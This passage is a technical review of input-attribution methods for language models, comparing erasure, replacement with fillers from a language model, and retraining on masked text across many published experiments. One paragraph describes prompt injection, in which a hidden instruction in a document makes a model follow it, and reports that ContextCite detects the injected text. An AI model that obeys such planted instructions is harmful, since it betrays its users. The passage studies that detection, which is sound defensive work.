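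Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, two small open models from 2024, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three question-answering and summarisation datasets. One measure was how far the statement's log-probability fell when they deleted the one, three or five top-ranked sentences. For the other, they summed the scores of the sentences left after each random ablation and checked whether those sums ranked the ablations in the same order as the actual probabilities. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradient norms and semantic similarity. No method can beat leave-one-out when the test deletes a single sentence, as with comprehensiveness, but leave-one-out needs a run for every sentence, and the Wikipedia articles in one dataset averaged 166 sentences. Both measures delete sentences, which again favours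 a deletion method over gradients.

The sentences ContextCite identified were also more influential than those found with Kernel SHAP's weighting, especially with few ablations. The properties that uniquely define Shapley values evidently don't guarantee the best predictions of the effect of removing text.

The case for removing words is strongest when a sentence causes a response without supporting it. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in a document so that the model will follow it. A search for supporting evidence might miss the instruction, but deleting it changes the response. ContextCite ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time, though two of the test sets had only about 20 examples each.

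ContextCite's scores predicted the effects of ablations less well when it used single words instead of sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest this is because a statement depends on many words, and those words depend strongly on each other. Deleting whole sentences can also change the meaning of the remaining text. For example, if a sentence about Charlie is deleted, "he" in the next sentence may refer to John.

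They also expect the linear fit to fail when many sentences repeat the same information. In the toy function with five interchangeable words, $f = \min(1, x_1 + \dots + x_5)$, Shapley values give each word 0.2. In a plain linear fit to random ablations, a word gets credit only for the cases where the other four are all missing, which happens one time in 16. Each word then scores about 0.06, and LASSO may round that down to zero, so a fact that a document states five times could seem to have no source.

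Removing words can also miss the source of a statement that follows from earlier parts of the response. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," deleting the birth date from the document may barely affect the second sentence, because the model can still work out the age from the first. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) addresses this by scoring the influence of every earlier piece of text, including the model's own, and multiplying the scores along each path. If the first sentence accounts for 0.7 of the influence on the age, and the document's birth date accounts for 0.9 of the influence on the first sentence, that path contributes 0.63. On Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, this improved existing attribution methods by up to 40% on average. Walker and Ewetz did not compare it with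 ContextCite. They also set negative scores to zero, so the method ignores text that counted against a statement.

### Confident answers to meaningless questions

The main objection to erasure is that models behave strangely on inputs with words missing. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from an input for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. They chose the words with a gradient approximation that, they report, picks the same words as leave-one-out. In one example, the question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" According to the passage, Tesla had used John Jacob Astor's money for experiments in Colorado Springs. With the question cut to "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

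This was typical. Questions shrank to 2.3 words on average when the passage was left intact. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the second sentence shrank to 1.5 words. People who saw the shortened questions scored 32 out of 100 on the reading task, compared with 81 with the full questions. When asked to choose between these shortened questions and ones shortened at random, they picked each kind about half the time.

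As an explanation, "did" gets an excellent sufficiency score, 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, even though it contains nothing about Tesla or money. The leave-one-out scores were also unstable. In a question about who won a free advertisement, removing one low-scoring word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important.

Defenders reply that these are true facts about the model, and Feng and colleagues partly agree. Another passage says where two football teams practised, and the question asks about the Broncos. Without the word "Broncos", a reader couldn't tell which team the question means, but the model's confidence hardly changes. Leave-one-out therefore assigns the word almost no importance. Feng and colleagues call that a failure of the model, not the method, because the model did ignore the word. They add that leave-one-out would miss a similar fault that appears only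 after several words are removed. Hase and colleagues, who are critics of erasure, concede that replacing words is unambiguously what changes a single trained model's confidence.

They object that people expect an attribution score to reflect what the model learned from its data, while the model's response to a fragment it never saw in training may depend on its random starting values. Feng and colleagues' results give some support to each side. When they fed 150 of the shortened sentence pairs to a network with a different design, it chose the same label as the first network, out of three, 81% of the time. Random starting values can't easily explain that, so both networks had probably learned the same shortcuts from the data.

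But Feng and colleagues then trained the models further to be uncertain about the shortened inputs. Accuracy on the reading task barely changed, from 77.4% to 78.0%, but the shortest questions that preserved the answer grew from 2.3 words to 5.0 on average. One question that had been reduced to "Did" was now reduced only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. Two models can therefore do about equally well on ordinary questions but respond very differently to fragments, and erasure scores depend on those responses.

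## The case for replacing words with plausible alternatives

Defenders of replacement argue that erasing a word leaves the classifier with a fragment to judge. They prefer to put another likely word in the same place and measure how the classifier's output changes. Two papers from 2020 proposed using a language model to supply those words.

Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, imagine a sentiment classifier that treats ungrammatical text as negative. It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece" as positive. Deleting "masterpiece" leaves "It's a", which the classifier labels as negative, so the word looks important. But deleting almost any other word would also break the grammar and make that word look important. In a negative review, the same classifier would hardly react to deletions, because broken grammar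 also pushes the output toward negative. The scores would reflect grammar more than sentiment. Replacing "masterpiece" with "classic" or "failure" keeps the grammar intact. Harbecke and Alt reject gradients for a similar reason, since a tiny change to an embedding gives an input that no text could produce.

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) report in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* that a trained classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. When they replaced the second comma with a padding token, the probability fell to 0.890. A comma carries no sentiment, so they attribute the fall to the unfamiliar input.

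### From a masked word to a score

Harbecke and Alt call their method OLM, and Kim and colleagues call theirs input marginalisation. The steps are nearly the same:

1. Hide one word of the input behind BERT's mask token.
2. Use BERT to estimate how likely each word in its vocabulary is to fill the gap.
3. Put the likely fillers into the gap, one at a time, and run the classifier on each new sentence.
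4. Average the classifier's outputs, giving more weight to likelier fillers.
5. Subtract the average from the output on the original sentence.

Write $f$ for the classifier's probability of the label, $x_{\setminus i}$ for the input without word $i$, and $w$ for a filler. The score is

$$r_i = f(x) - \sum_w p(w \mid x_{\setminus i})\, f(x_{\setminus i}, w)$$

The original word is itself one of the fillers, so it counts towards the average.

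OLM estimates the average from 100 random draws per word. Kim and colleagues use every token in BERT's 30,522-token vocabulary with a probability above 0.00001, which gave an average of 791 fillers per word. The resulting scores correlated at 0.9999 with scores from the full vocabulary. They also compare log-odds, $\log_2\frac{p}{1-p}$, instead of probabilities, which stretches differences between probabilities near 0 or near 1.

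In one of Harbecke and Alt's examples, RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, correctly classified the film review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative. BERT's replacements for "forced" included "cold" and "old", which left the prediction almost certainly negative, and "warm", "beautiful" and "wonderful", each of which lowered the probability of "negative" to below 0.001. Replacement therefore gave "forced" a high score, while deletion and the gradient methods they tried did not. The example also reveals a weakness in the classifier, because a review that calls a film "thoroughly condescending" does not become positive just because it opens with "wonderful".

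Harbecke and Alt also calculate the standard deviation of the outputs across fillers. This measures how sensitive the classifier is to that position, regardless of which word is there.

Harbecke and Alt also defend OLM with axioms. One axiom, class zero-sum, requires a word's scores for all the labels to add up to zero, since evidence for one label is evidence against the others. OLM satisfies it because the label probabilities add up to 1 both before and after a replacement. Harbecke and Alt say that no method can satisfy both this axiom and completeness, which they define as the scores adding up to the model's output. This is true under their definition, because the scores for all labels would then total 1 rather than 0. But integrated gradients scores add up to the change in the model's output from a baseline, and those changes cancel out across labels, so that version of completeness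 is compatible with class zero-sum.

### The first experiments

Harbecke and Alt compared OLM with other methods on three tasks, using RoBERTa classifiers. The correlation between OLM and deletion scores was 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for film reviews and 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The low figure for grammar makes sense, because deleting a word often creates the kind of error that the classifier looks for, while BERT's fillers tend to avoid one. The correlation between OLM and integrated gradients was never above 0.35. These figures show that the method of removal matters, but not which method is right, and Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that no general test exists.

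Kim and colleagues tried to show that replacement gives better scores than erasure that puts a padding token in place of the word. Their film-review dataset has sentiment tags for single words. Words tagged neutral scored 0.053 on average with replacement and 0.175 with erasure. In positive reviews, the ten top-ranked words covered 72% of the positive words with replacement and 64% with erasure. Since people assigned the tags, these results concern plausibility.

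Replacement also handled softening words better than erasure. In a review that called a film "a bit disappointing", erasure did not capture the effect of "bit". Replacement compares "bit" with stronger alternatives such as "very", so the word correctly counted against the label "negative".

The faithfulness test replaced the top-ranked words in 700 reviews with words sampled from BERT, up to 20% of each review, and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's confidence. A lower area is better, because confidence should fall quickly when important words are replaced. Input marginalisation scored 0.497, compared with 0.528 for erasure with a padding token and 0.517 for erasure with the unknown-word token.

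### Words that the context gives away

Suppose a classifier gives a label a probability of 0.90. A language model gives the original word a probability of 0.95, and the classifier's output with the other fillers is 0.10. The average is

$$0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.86$$

so the word scores 0.90 − 0.86 = 0.04. Yet deleting the word lowers the output to 0.30, which gives it a leave-one-out score of 0.60. In general, if the original word has probability $q$ and the average output with the other fillers is $\bar f$, the score is

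$$r_i = (1-q)\,\big(f(x) - \bar f\big)$$

The factor $1-q$ depends only on the language model, so a word that is easy to guess scores near zero however much the classifier uses it.

The main theoretical objection to input marginalisation in *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) is that a word BERT can easily predict from its context is mostly replaced by itself, so it scores near zero even if it matters to the classifier. In one example, the classifier must decide whether "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff" contradicts a sentence about preparing cars for racing. BERT gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997, "air" 0.988 and "balloons" 0.963, because any two of these words make the third easy to predict. All three words received attribution scores near zero, and still did after Pham and colleagues had randomised the classifier's last layer three times.

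Across three datasets, BERT's first guess was the original word between 49% and 65% of the time, with an average probability of at least 0.81 when it was right. Pham and colleagues conclude that the score of a word that BERT guesses correctly can't exceed about 0.19.

That ceiling applies to differences in probability, which OLM uses. Input marginalisation uses log-odds, which can turn a small difference in probability into a large score. If a classifier's output is 0.999 with the original word, which has a probability of 0.81, and 0.50 with the other fillers, the average output is 0.904. That is only 0.095 lower, but the log-odds fall by 6.7. Even with log-odds, Pham and colleagues found input marginalisation less sensitive than leave-one-out to damage to the classifier. When they randomised the last layer of film-review classifiers, the scores of 62% of the words changed sign under input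 marginalisation, compared with 71% under leave-one-out.

Leaving the original word out of the average would raise the score in the invented example to 0.80, but Pham and colleagues object that the remaining fillers together have almost no probability. BERT's next most probable filler after "hot" was "compressed", and a sentence about compressed air balloons is the sort of strange input that replacement is supposed to avoid.

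The same arithmetic helps explain why replacement works well for punctuation. With "not" in place of the comma, the probability that "It's also, clearly, great fun" is positive would fall to 0.457. But BERT gives "not" a probability of 0.002 there, so it adds only about 0.001 to the comma's score. Giving unlikely replacements so little weight seems right for a comma, but not for "hot", which a classifier might really use.

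### One missing word or many

Pham and colleagues also dispute Kim and colleagues' test of faithfulness. It graded words by replacing them with BERT's suggestions, which is how input marginalisation chooses its scores in the first place. The test also left out the simplest baseline, deleting a word and closing the gap. When Pham and colleagues added it, each method won under the grading that resembled it (lower is better):

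| Dataset | How the test removes words | Input marginalisation | Leave-one-out by deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Deletes them | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Film reviews | Replaces them using BERT | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Sentence pairs | Deletes them | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| Sentence pairs | Replaces them using BERT | 0.282 | 0.333 |

Pham and colleagues then used a retraining test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which deletes the top-ranked words from every training and test example, trains new classifiers on what is left and measures their accuracy. If the deleted words mattered, accuracy should fall sharply. Deleting the top 10% of words from film reviews lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 74.6% when leave-one-out ranked the words, and to 76.2% when input marginalisation did. Deleting random words lowered it only to 89.2%. The difference between leave-one-out and input marginalisation was significant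 in only this one of six such comparisons, three of which used BERT to fill the gaps. They found no evidence that replacement improves the scores when only one word is missing.

LIME did benefit. Pham and colleagues changed it so that BERT's most likely words filled the gaps that LIME normally leaves. After deleting the top 10%, 20% and 30% of words and retraining, they got these accuracies:

| Words deleted | Ordinary LIME | LIME with BERT's fillers |
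|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| 20% | 75.3% | 72.2% |
| 30% | 77.5% | 70.8% |

The advantage also appeared when BERT filled the gaps in the retraining data, though it almost disappeared at 30%. The comparison used only film reviews, and the scores were meant to explain the original classifier, not a retrained one. Agreement with human highlights didn't improve.

Pham and colleagues' explanation is that one missing word does little damage, so replacement has much more to repair in LIME, whose samples are missing about half their words. Deleting a single word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points, while LIME's samples lowered it by 16 to 26. The explanation is plausible, but accuracy only changes when labels do, and the comma in Kim and colleagues' example got a misleading score without changing the label. Fillers don't repair all the damage when many words are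 missing, since Hase and colleagues still found a loss of accuracy under marginalisation.

### Conditioning on the context or ignoring it

OLM and input marginalisation choose fillers that fit the surrounding words. Kim and colleagues tried drawing fillers without looking at the context, either with equal probability for every token or according to each token's frequency in the training data. They judged the results by looking at examples, and found the scores from equal probabilities inaccurate and those from frequencies still misleading. BERT's fillers gave better results, and the best came from a version of BERT trained further on film reviews. In one example, this extra training lowered the score of "film" from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321.

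Kim and colleagues count this as an improvement, because "film" shouldn't affect the sentiment of a review. But the change came from the language model, which had presumably learned to assign "film" a high probability in film reviews. The classifier was the same in both cases. The score therefore depends on both models, and a better language model could make a classifier's reliance on a predictable word harder to detect.

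The two choices answer different questions. Conditioning on the context asks how much a word adds to what the other words already imply. Ignoring the context asks how much the output depends on the word itself, whatever its neighbours are. Suppose half of all texts contain "stepping stone" and the rest contain neither word. A classifier outputs 1 if it finds "stone" and 0 otherwise, and it ignores "stepping". For a text that contains both words:

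| Method | Score of "stepping" | Score of "stone" |
|---|---|---|
| One word at a time, conditional | 0 | 0 |
| One word at a time, unconditional | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values, conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shapley values, unconditional | 0 | 0.5 |

Conditional fillers always restore "stone" when "stepping" is present, so both words score zero when the analyst replaces them one at a time. Shapley values also include the case where both words are missing. The average output is then 0.5, and restoring either word raises it to 1, so "stepping" gets half the credit even though the classifier doesn't use it. Unconditional fillers give all the credit to "stone", which is correct as a description of the classifier, but they do this by creating texts with "stepping" and without "stone", a combination the classifier was never trained on.

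Harbecke and Alt argue for conditioning on the whole input because the fillers should look as natural as possible to the classifier. This suits someone who wants to know what information a word adds, but it can be badly misleading about which words the classifier uses. Pham and colleagues suggest scoring a whole phrase such as "hot air balloons" together, which would avoid part of the problem. Kim and colleagues' formula allows this by filling one gap and then using that filler to predict the next. Sampling and occlusion, a method from 2019, instead resamples the words around a phrase, but it still blanks out the phrase itself.

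### Replacement for text generators

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, extended replacement to text generators. Their method starts with random scores for the tokens in a prompt. It then replaces a random 30% of the tokens with RoBERTa's predictions and records the fall $\Delta p$ in the probability of the generator's next token. The scores of the replaced tokens rise by

$$\log\frac{1+\Delta p}{1-\Delta p}$$

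and the scores of the others fall by the same amount. For example, if the probability falls by 0.4, each replaced token gains 0.85. The process repeats until RoBERTa can replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores and the original next token is still among the generator's top three. A softmax then makes every score positive, so ReAGent can't show that a token counted against the output.

Zhao and Shan tested six GPT and OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters on three tasks: completing a sentence with a related word, answering "why" questions about short stories, and continuing biographies. They used softer versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which set more or fewer of a token's embedding numbers to zero depending on its score. On the sentence-completion task, ReAGent's comprehensiveness averaged 5.40 on a logarithmic scale where random scores get 0, and integrated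 gradients was second with 1.87. When Zhao and Shan averaged the results by task and by model, ReAGent was best in 17 of 18 comparisons, but both sets of averages use the same results. ReAGent also did worse than another method in some individual cases. On biographies with the smaller GPT-2 model, it scored 1.11 for comprehensiveness and LIME scored 3.58.

These tests erase parts of the input, so they don't obviously favour a replacement method. But it is unclear whether the plausible fillers caused the good results. Zhao and Shan also tried random tokens from the vocabulary, and comprehensiveness was higher than with RoBERTa's fillers for all six models. For the larger GPT-2 model, it was 8.17 with random tokens and 5.11 with RoBERTa. Sufficiency was higher with random tokens for four of the six. The random version needed thousands of steps on average, compared with 108 to 364 for RoBERTa,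 so it had far more chances to refine its scores. These results support RoBERTa as the faster choice, but they don't show that plausible words make the scores more faithful. The comparison also didn't include plain leave-one-out.

ReAGent remains a common baseline. Walker and Ewetz used it with Longformer, a model for longer texts, to fill bigger gaps. In tests by Pramanik and colleagues, ReAGent consistently came second to their own method, HETA. On GPT-J, HETA's comprehensiveness score was more than twice ReAGent's.

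ConceptX, introduced in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025), scores only content words and looks at the whole response instead of the next token. It samples combinations of words to keep, much as Shapley methods do, and measures how similar the new response is in meaning to the original one, or to another target such as a biased answer. It can delete the words it leaves out, replace them with antonyms, or replace them with neutral alternatives from GPT-4o mini. Using a neutral alternative avoids averaging the original word back in, so a predictable word can still get a high score. However, the score then depends on what GPT-4o mini treats as neutral.

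Amara and colleagues tested the ConceptX methods on Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o mini by keeping only the top-ranked words and putting ellipses in place of the rest. The methods matched or beat TokenSHAP, a Shapley method that deletes tokens. This isn't clear evidence for replacing words rather than deleting them, because one of the ConceptX methods also deletes words. Editing the words that ConceptX identified in harmful prompts lowered the attack success rate from 0.463 to 0.242.

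A replacement can also change a response for reasons unrelated to the meaning of the word. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that models may react to any change in a prompt, including one that preserves its meaning. If swapping "woman" for "man" changes the responses no more than a rewording with the same meaning does, the analyst can't attribute the difference to gender. Replacement and deletion scores therefore both need to be compared with the effect of such a rewording.

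*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* applies input marginalisation using the generator's own probabilities, without a second language model. A text generator predicts each token only from earlier ones, so it can't directly fill a gap in the middle of a prompt. The method instead uses Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each filler given the earlier text by the probability of the later text given both, then rescaling the products to sum to 1.

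Suppose "hot" has a probability of 0.01 after "A group of people prepare" and "big" has 0.04. If "air balloons" follows "hot" with a probability of 0.5 and "big" with 0.001, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.005 for "hot" and 0.00004 for "big". If these are the only two candidates, normalizing gives "hot" a probability of 0.992. The attribution score is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability given the original prompt to its average probability over the fillers.

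Predictable words still get low scores. If the original token has a probability of $q$, the average probability of the response can't be lower than $q$ times its original probability, so the score can't exceed $-\log q$. For $q = 0.95$, the limit is about 0.05. In tests on seven prompts and eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, most tokens with scores near zero were easy to guess from context.

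The method also reports the entropy of the fillers, which is low when only a few tokens fit the gap. If a token scores near zero and the entropy is high, many other tokens could have replaced it and left the response about as likely. If the entropy is low, the score may be small only because the token was predictable, so it doesn't show that the model ignored the token.

Negative scores can help improve a prompt. When a prompt began with the heading "Passage", Llama-3.2-1B gave a muddled answer to a question about a space probe. The second half of that word had a negative score, and the model would have replaced it with part of "Sentence". Changing the heading to "Sentence" produced a more coherent answer.

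## The case for training the model to accept missing words

Erasure and replacement both adjust the input to suit a trained model. Another approach is to train the model on texts with missing words, so that erasing a word no longer produces an unfamiliar input.

Earlier critics of erasure complained that nobody could tell whether a drop in confidence came from the lost information or from the strangeness of the input. Hase and colleagues accept that in a single trained model the change of words is plainly the cause, so they don't rely on this complaint. Training on such inputs might have led to a different output, but it would also have produced a different model.

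Their own objection is that readers expect a score to reflect what the model learned from data. They call an explanation that conveys other information "socially misaligned", a term they borrow from Jacovi and Goldberg.

Their example is a BERT classifier trained on a sentiment dictionary in which every entry is a single word. Masking that word leaves only the mask token, so a word's score is the model's confidence on the word minus its confidence on the mask token. No entry contained the mask token, so the training data didn't determine the confidence on it. Suppose that confidence is 0.50 after one training run and 0.80 after another with a different random seed. A word with a confidence of 0.90 then scores 0.40 in the first model and 0.10 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency have the same problem because they also depend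 on outputs for altered texts.

### Training on erased inputs

Hase and colleagues propose a remedy they call counterfactual training, which adds a second copy of each text to the training batch. The copy keeps the original label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens.

A review can keep its original label after words are removed, even though a review without "superb" might no longer be positive. The model trains on many such fragments, and its loss is lowest when it gives each label its probability given the remaining words. If 70% of the reviews that produce a certain fragment are positive, the best output for that fragment is a 0.70 probability of a positive label.

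Ideally, training would remove the same words that attribution methods remove. That could require up to 1,000 times as many forward passes, and the right words to remove would change with every update to the model. Hase and colleagues tried this only in the last round of training, and the resulting models sometimes scored much like standard ones. They removed words at random instead, so a text with carefully chosen words missing may still be unusual for the model.

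### Which replace function disturbs the model least

To gauge how unfamiliar altered texts are, Hase and colleagues removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured how much accuracy fell. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on two datasets, with ten random seeds each. In SNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews.

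The two best functions were blocking attention to the removed tokens and replacing them with the mask token. The better of the two beat the third-best by up to 1.6 points for BERT on SNLI and up to 5.5 for RoBERTa. Zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token for BERT on SST-2. Marginalisation, which averages predictions over fillers from a language model, was often more than 10 points worse than the best function.

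The result for marginalisation is weaker evidence against it than it looks. Because it is slow, Hase and colleagues tested it on one randomly shortened version of each text, but used a majority vote over ten versions for the other four functions. With 80% of tokens removed, one version contains only 20% of the text, while ten versions together cover 89% of it on average. This problem doesn't affect the comparison among the other four functions.

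For BERT on SNLI, they also trained models on erased inputs with every function except marginalisation. This improved accuracy on shortened texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between functions. With 80% of tokens removed, blocking attention was still 2.2 points better than zero vectors.

The training lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.7 points on average, but that figure comes from a separate set of models covering six datasets. Accuracy fell most on articles about clinical trials, from 58.8% to 57.4%, and rose slightly on a fact-checking dataset.

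These results show that the retrained models handle missing words better, but they don't directly show that attributions depend less on the seed. That would require comparing attributions from different seeds. Hase and colleagues don't claim that retraining removes the seed's influence, and they leave measuring the size of that influence to later work.

### Attribution methods on standard and retrained models

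Hase and colleagues then compared attribution methods on BERT with a limit of about 1,000 forward and backward passes. LIME spent almost all of its passes on shortened texts, and integrated gradients used 498 forward and 498 backward passes. Random search tried random sets of words and kept the set with the best score.

Parallel local search, the paper's own method, starts from ten random sets of words. At each step it swaps a word in the set for one outside it, and keeps the swap only if the score improves. In the table, the first number in each cell is for standard models and the second is for models trained on inputs with words erased. Scores are confidence differences multiplied by 100. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

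| Method | SNLI sufficiency (lower is better) | SNLI comprehensiveness (higher is better) | BoolQ sufficiency | BoolQ comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 → 32.9 | 34.0 → 43.2 | 20.8 → 9.1 | 16.8 → 12.2 |
| LIME | 20.0 → 27.1 | 82.2 → 75.3 | 2.2 → −1.6 | 52.0 → 36.3 |
| Random search | −1.5 → 15.4 | 87.4 → 84.6 | −0.6 → −2.5 | 55.8 → 31.6 |
| Parallel local search | −1.7 → 14.2 | 88.0 → 86.2 | −1.2 → −3.5 | 72.8 → 47.8 |

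Across these two datasets and three others, parallel local search had the best sufficiency in all ten comparisons and the best comprehensiveness in nine. It beat LIME by as much as 21.7 points on sufficiency (standard SNLI models) and 20.8 points on comprehensiveness (standard BoolQ models). Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of the ten comparisons, but LIME did better on comprehensiveness in seven. Integrated gradients did worse than random search in every comparison.

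A search that uses the test score to choose its words should do well on that test. The search also got more computation, with 1,000 passes for each of the four cutoffs, while LIME computed one ranking and used it for all four. When Hase and colleagues cut the search budget to 250 passes per cutoff, search methods beat LIME in 15 of 24 comparisons and lost in 8. On short film-review sentences, they could check every possible set of words, and parallel local search came within 0.01 points of the best possible comprehensiveness.

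An explanation with a perfect score may still not be what people want. Hase and colleagues discuss a model that decides whether a string contains more 8s than 1s. Search can return a single 8 as the explanation, because that digit alone preserves the answer, even though the model counts all the digits. They reply that the fault is in the objective, and that the same search could use a better definition of "used by the model".

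### Why scores often get worse after retraining

On standard SNLI models, the token sets found by parallel local search left the classifier more confident, on average, than the full text did. At the strictest cutoff, such a set contains only two tokens, which resembles the question that Feng and colleagues reduced to "did". After retraining, the search could no longer find sets that good, and sufficiency, for which lower is better, rose from −1.7 to 14.2.

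Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar fragments often push a standard model's confidence towards 0 or 1, so a search has many extreme outputs to choose from. A retrained model has learned that two words are rarely enough to determine the answer. Its confidence on fragments is therefore more moderate, which makes both scores harder to optimise. Hase and colleagues conclude that it would be a mistake to prefer standard models because they seem easier to explain.

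This may also explain why integrated gradients moved the other way, with sufficiency improving on all five datasets after retraining. If a retrained model keeps moderate confidence on almost any fragment, its confidence drops less when a method chooses poor fragments. The plain gradient's sufficiency on BoolQ also improved, from 30.8 to 16.4. Neither improvement necessarily means that the method became better at finding the words the model uses.

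The comprehensiveness scores may also be lower for another reason. Training on erased inputs rewards a model for using whatever evidence is left, so it may learn to rely on other words when the main ones are missing. Removing the top words would then change its predictions less because training had changed how it classifies ordinary texts, not only how it handles texts with missing words. The scores can't separate these two effects.

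### Masked fine-tuning

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) refined the procedure in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. Their masked fine-tuning leaves half of each batch intact. For each text in the other half, it draws a masking rate between 0% and 100% and masks that share of the tokens at random. This trains the model on every level of masking, whereas the shortened copies in the earlier procedure never kept more than half of the text. This training is needed because pretraining masks only about 12% to 15% of tokens, and ordinary fine-tuning can undo what the model learned about the mask token.

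Madsen and colleagues tested two sizes of RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets with five seeds each. They found no loss of performance on intact texts, though training took roughly twice as many passes through the data. On two synthetic reasoning datasets, some runs of the larger model failed to train properly, at worst three of the five.

They also tested the models with every token masked, which leaves only the text's length visible. A sensible classifier should then do at least as well as one that always guesses the most common label. The models fell below this baseline after ordinary fine-tuning but reached it after masked fine-tuning.

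Random masking is still different from masking the words that an attribution ranks highest, so Madsen and colleagues added a statistical test called MaSF. It works in three steps:

1. Record how the network's internal values are distributed over randomly masked validation texts.
2. For each test text, masked according to an attribution, calculate how unusual its internal values are.
3. Combine the results into one p-value for the whole test set. A value below 0.05 counts as evidence that some of the texts are out-of-distribution.

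Models passed the MaSF test consistently only after masked fine-tuning. A pass shows only that the test found no sign that the texts were unfamiliar. MaSF can also raise false alarms. It flagged fully masked texts on a few datasets where the classifiers performed fine, probably because very few of the validation texts it uses for comparison are masked that heavily.

To compare attribution methods, they masked the top-ranked tokens in steps, recomputing the scores after each step, and plotted the model's performance. The results below are the area between this curve and the curve for random masking. Higher is better, and a negative value means the method did worse than random. "Unsigned" scores ignore whether a token supports the label or counts against it.

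| Method | Film-review sentences | Synthetic reasoning stories |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient times input, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Integrated gradients, unsigned | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Leave-one-out, unsigned | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Beam search | 56.4 | 41.1 |

Beam search looks for the order of masking that lowers performance fastest, so it optimises the test itself. Madsen and colleagues conclude that word-masking methods are consistently the most faithful. The results on film reviews strongly support this. On the reasoning stories, however, signed integrated gradients did as well as signed leave-one-out, and whether a method was signed mattered much more than whether it used gradients or masking.

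They also claim that masked fine-tuning makes the attributions themselves more faithful. They couldn't test this by comparing the same methods on ordinary models, because the measurement is valid only for models trained on masked text. The nearest comparison is an earlier test that retrains the model after each round of masking. On film reviews, unsigned integrated gradients scored 13.7 in the new test, which is 45.3% of the theoretical best for an unsigned method. The corresponding figure in the earlier test was 32.9%, but both the models and the tests differ.

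### Compatible training for text generators

Masked fine-tuning relies on a mask token, which most text generators don't have. Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, showed that a generator can learn to handle missing words without one. They used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and hid words by blocking attention to them. The original model handled gaps badly. If the only visible token was "the", anywhere except at the start of the text, its top prediction for the next word was "the" again.

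During the extra training, the model saw the full context half the time. The rest of the time, the software randomly picked how many tokens to keep, then chose that many at random. If it had instead drawn from all possible subsets with equal probability, the model would almost never have seen a short one, because 99% of the subsets of a 1,024-token text contain between 464 and 560 tokens.

The training took 15 hours on a single GPU. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error on new text, improved from 18.3 to 17.1. Vafa and colleagues attribute this to the test texts being similar to the extra training data. A translation model they trained in a similar way kept its quality score of 34.8.

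They call the goal compatibility. A model's prediction from an incomplete text should equal the average of its predictions over everything that could fill the gap. For a classifier $f$ and a missing word $i$, this means

$$f(x_{\setminus i}) = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{\setminus i})\, f(x_{\setminus i}, w)$$

The right-hand side is the average that input marginalisation estimates with a separate language model. So if training succeeds perfectly, leave-one-out and replacement give the same score, and leave-one-out needs only one run per word. This equivalence also means that retraining doesn't solve the problem of predictable words. If the rest of the sentence makes a word easy to predict, removing that word will hardly change a perfectly trained model's output.

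To test the effect on explanations, Vafa and colleagues wrote 175 short passages. In one, the narrator lands in Japan, mentions an irrelevant dream about a grandmother, and then names the capital. A greedy search started from the last word before the answer and kept adding whichever word most raised the probability of "Tokyo", until "Tokyo" was the model's top prediction. On average, the search needed 7.1 tokens with the retrained model and 13.1 with the original. The share of explanations that completely avoided the irrelevant sentence rose from 30% to 43%. Gradient and attention methods also needed fewer tokens after retraining. For integrated gradients, the number fell from 34.9 to 28.1.

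Retraining made it harder to find a few words that preserved the answer on SNLI, but easier for GPT-2. The number of possible answers probably explains the difference. A classifier with three labels can easily give the right one when shown a meaningless fragment, while GPT-2 chooses from tens of thousands of tokens.

### Whether the scores explain the model in use

One objection is that retraining produces a new model, so its attributions are weak evidence about the original. Madsen and colleagues agree that the measured model and the deployed model must be the same. They criticise remove-and-retrain tests for breaking this rule, and propose deploying the model that went through masked fine-tuning. That works for a team that trains its own classifier and can accept a small loss of accuracy, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to explain a model already in service.

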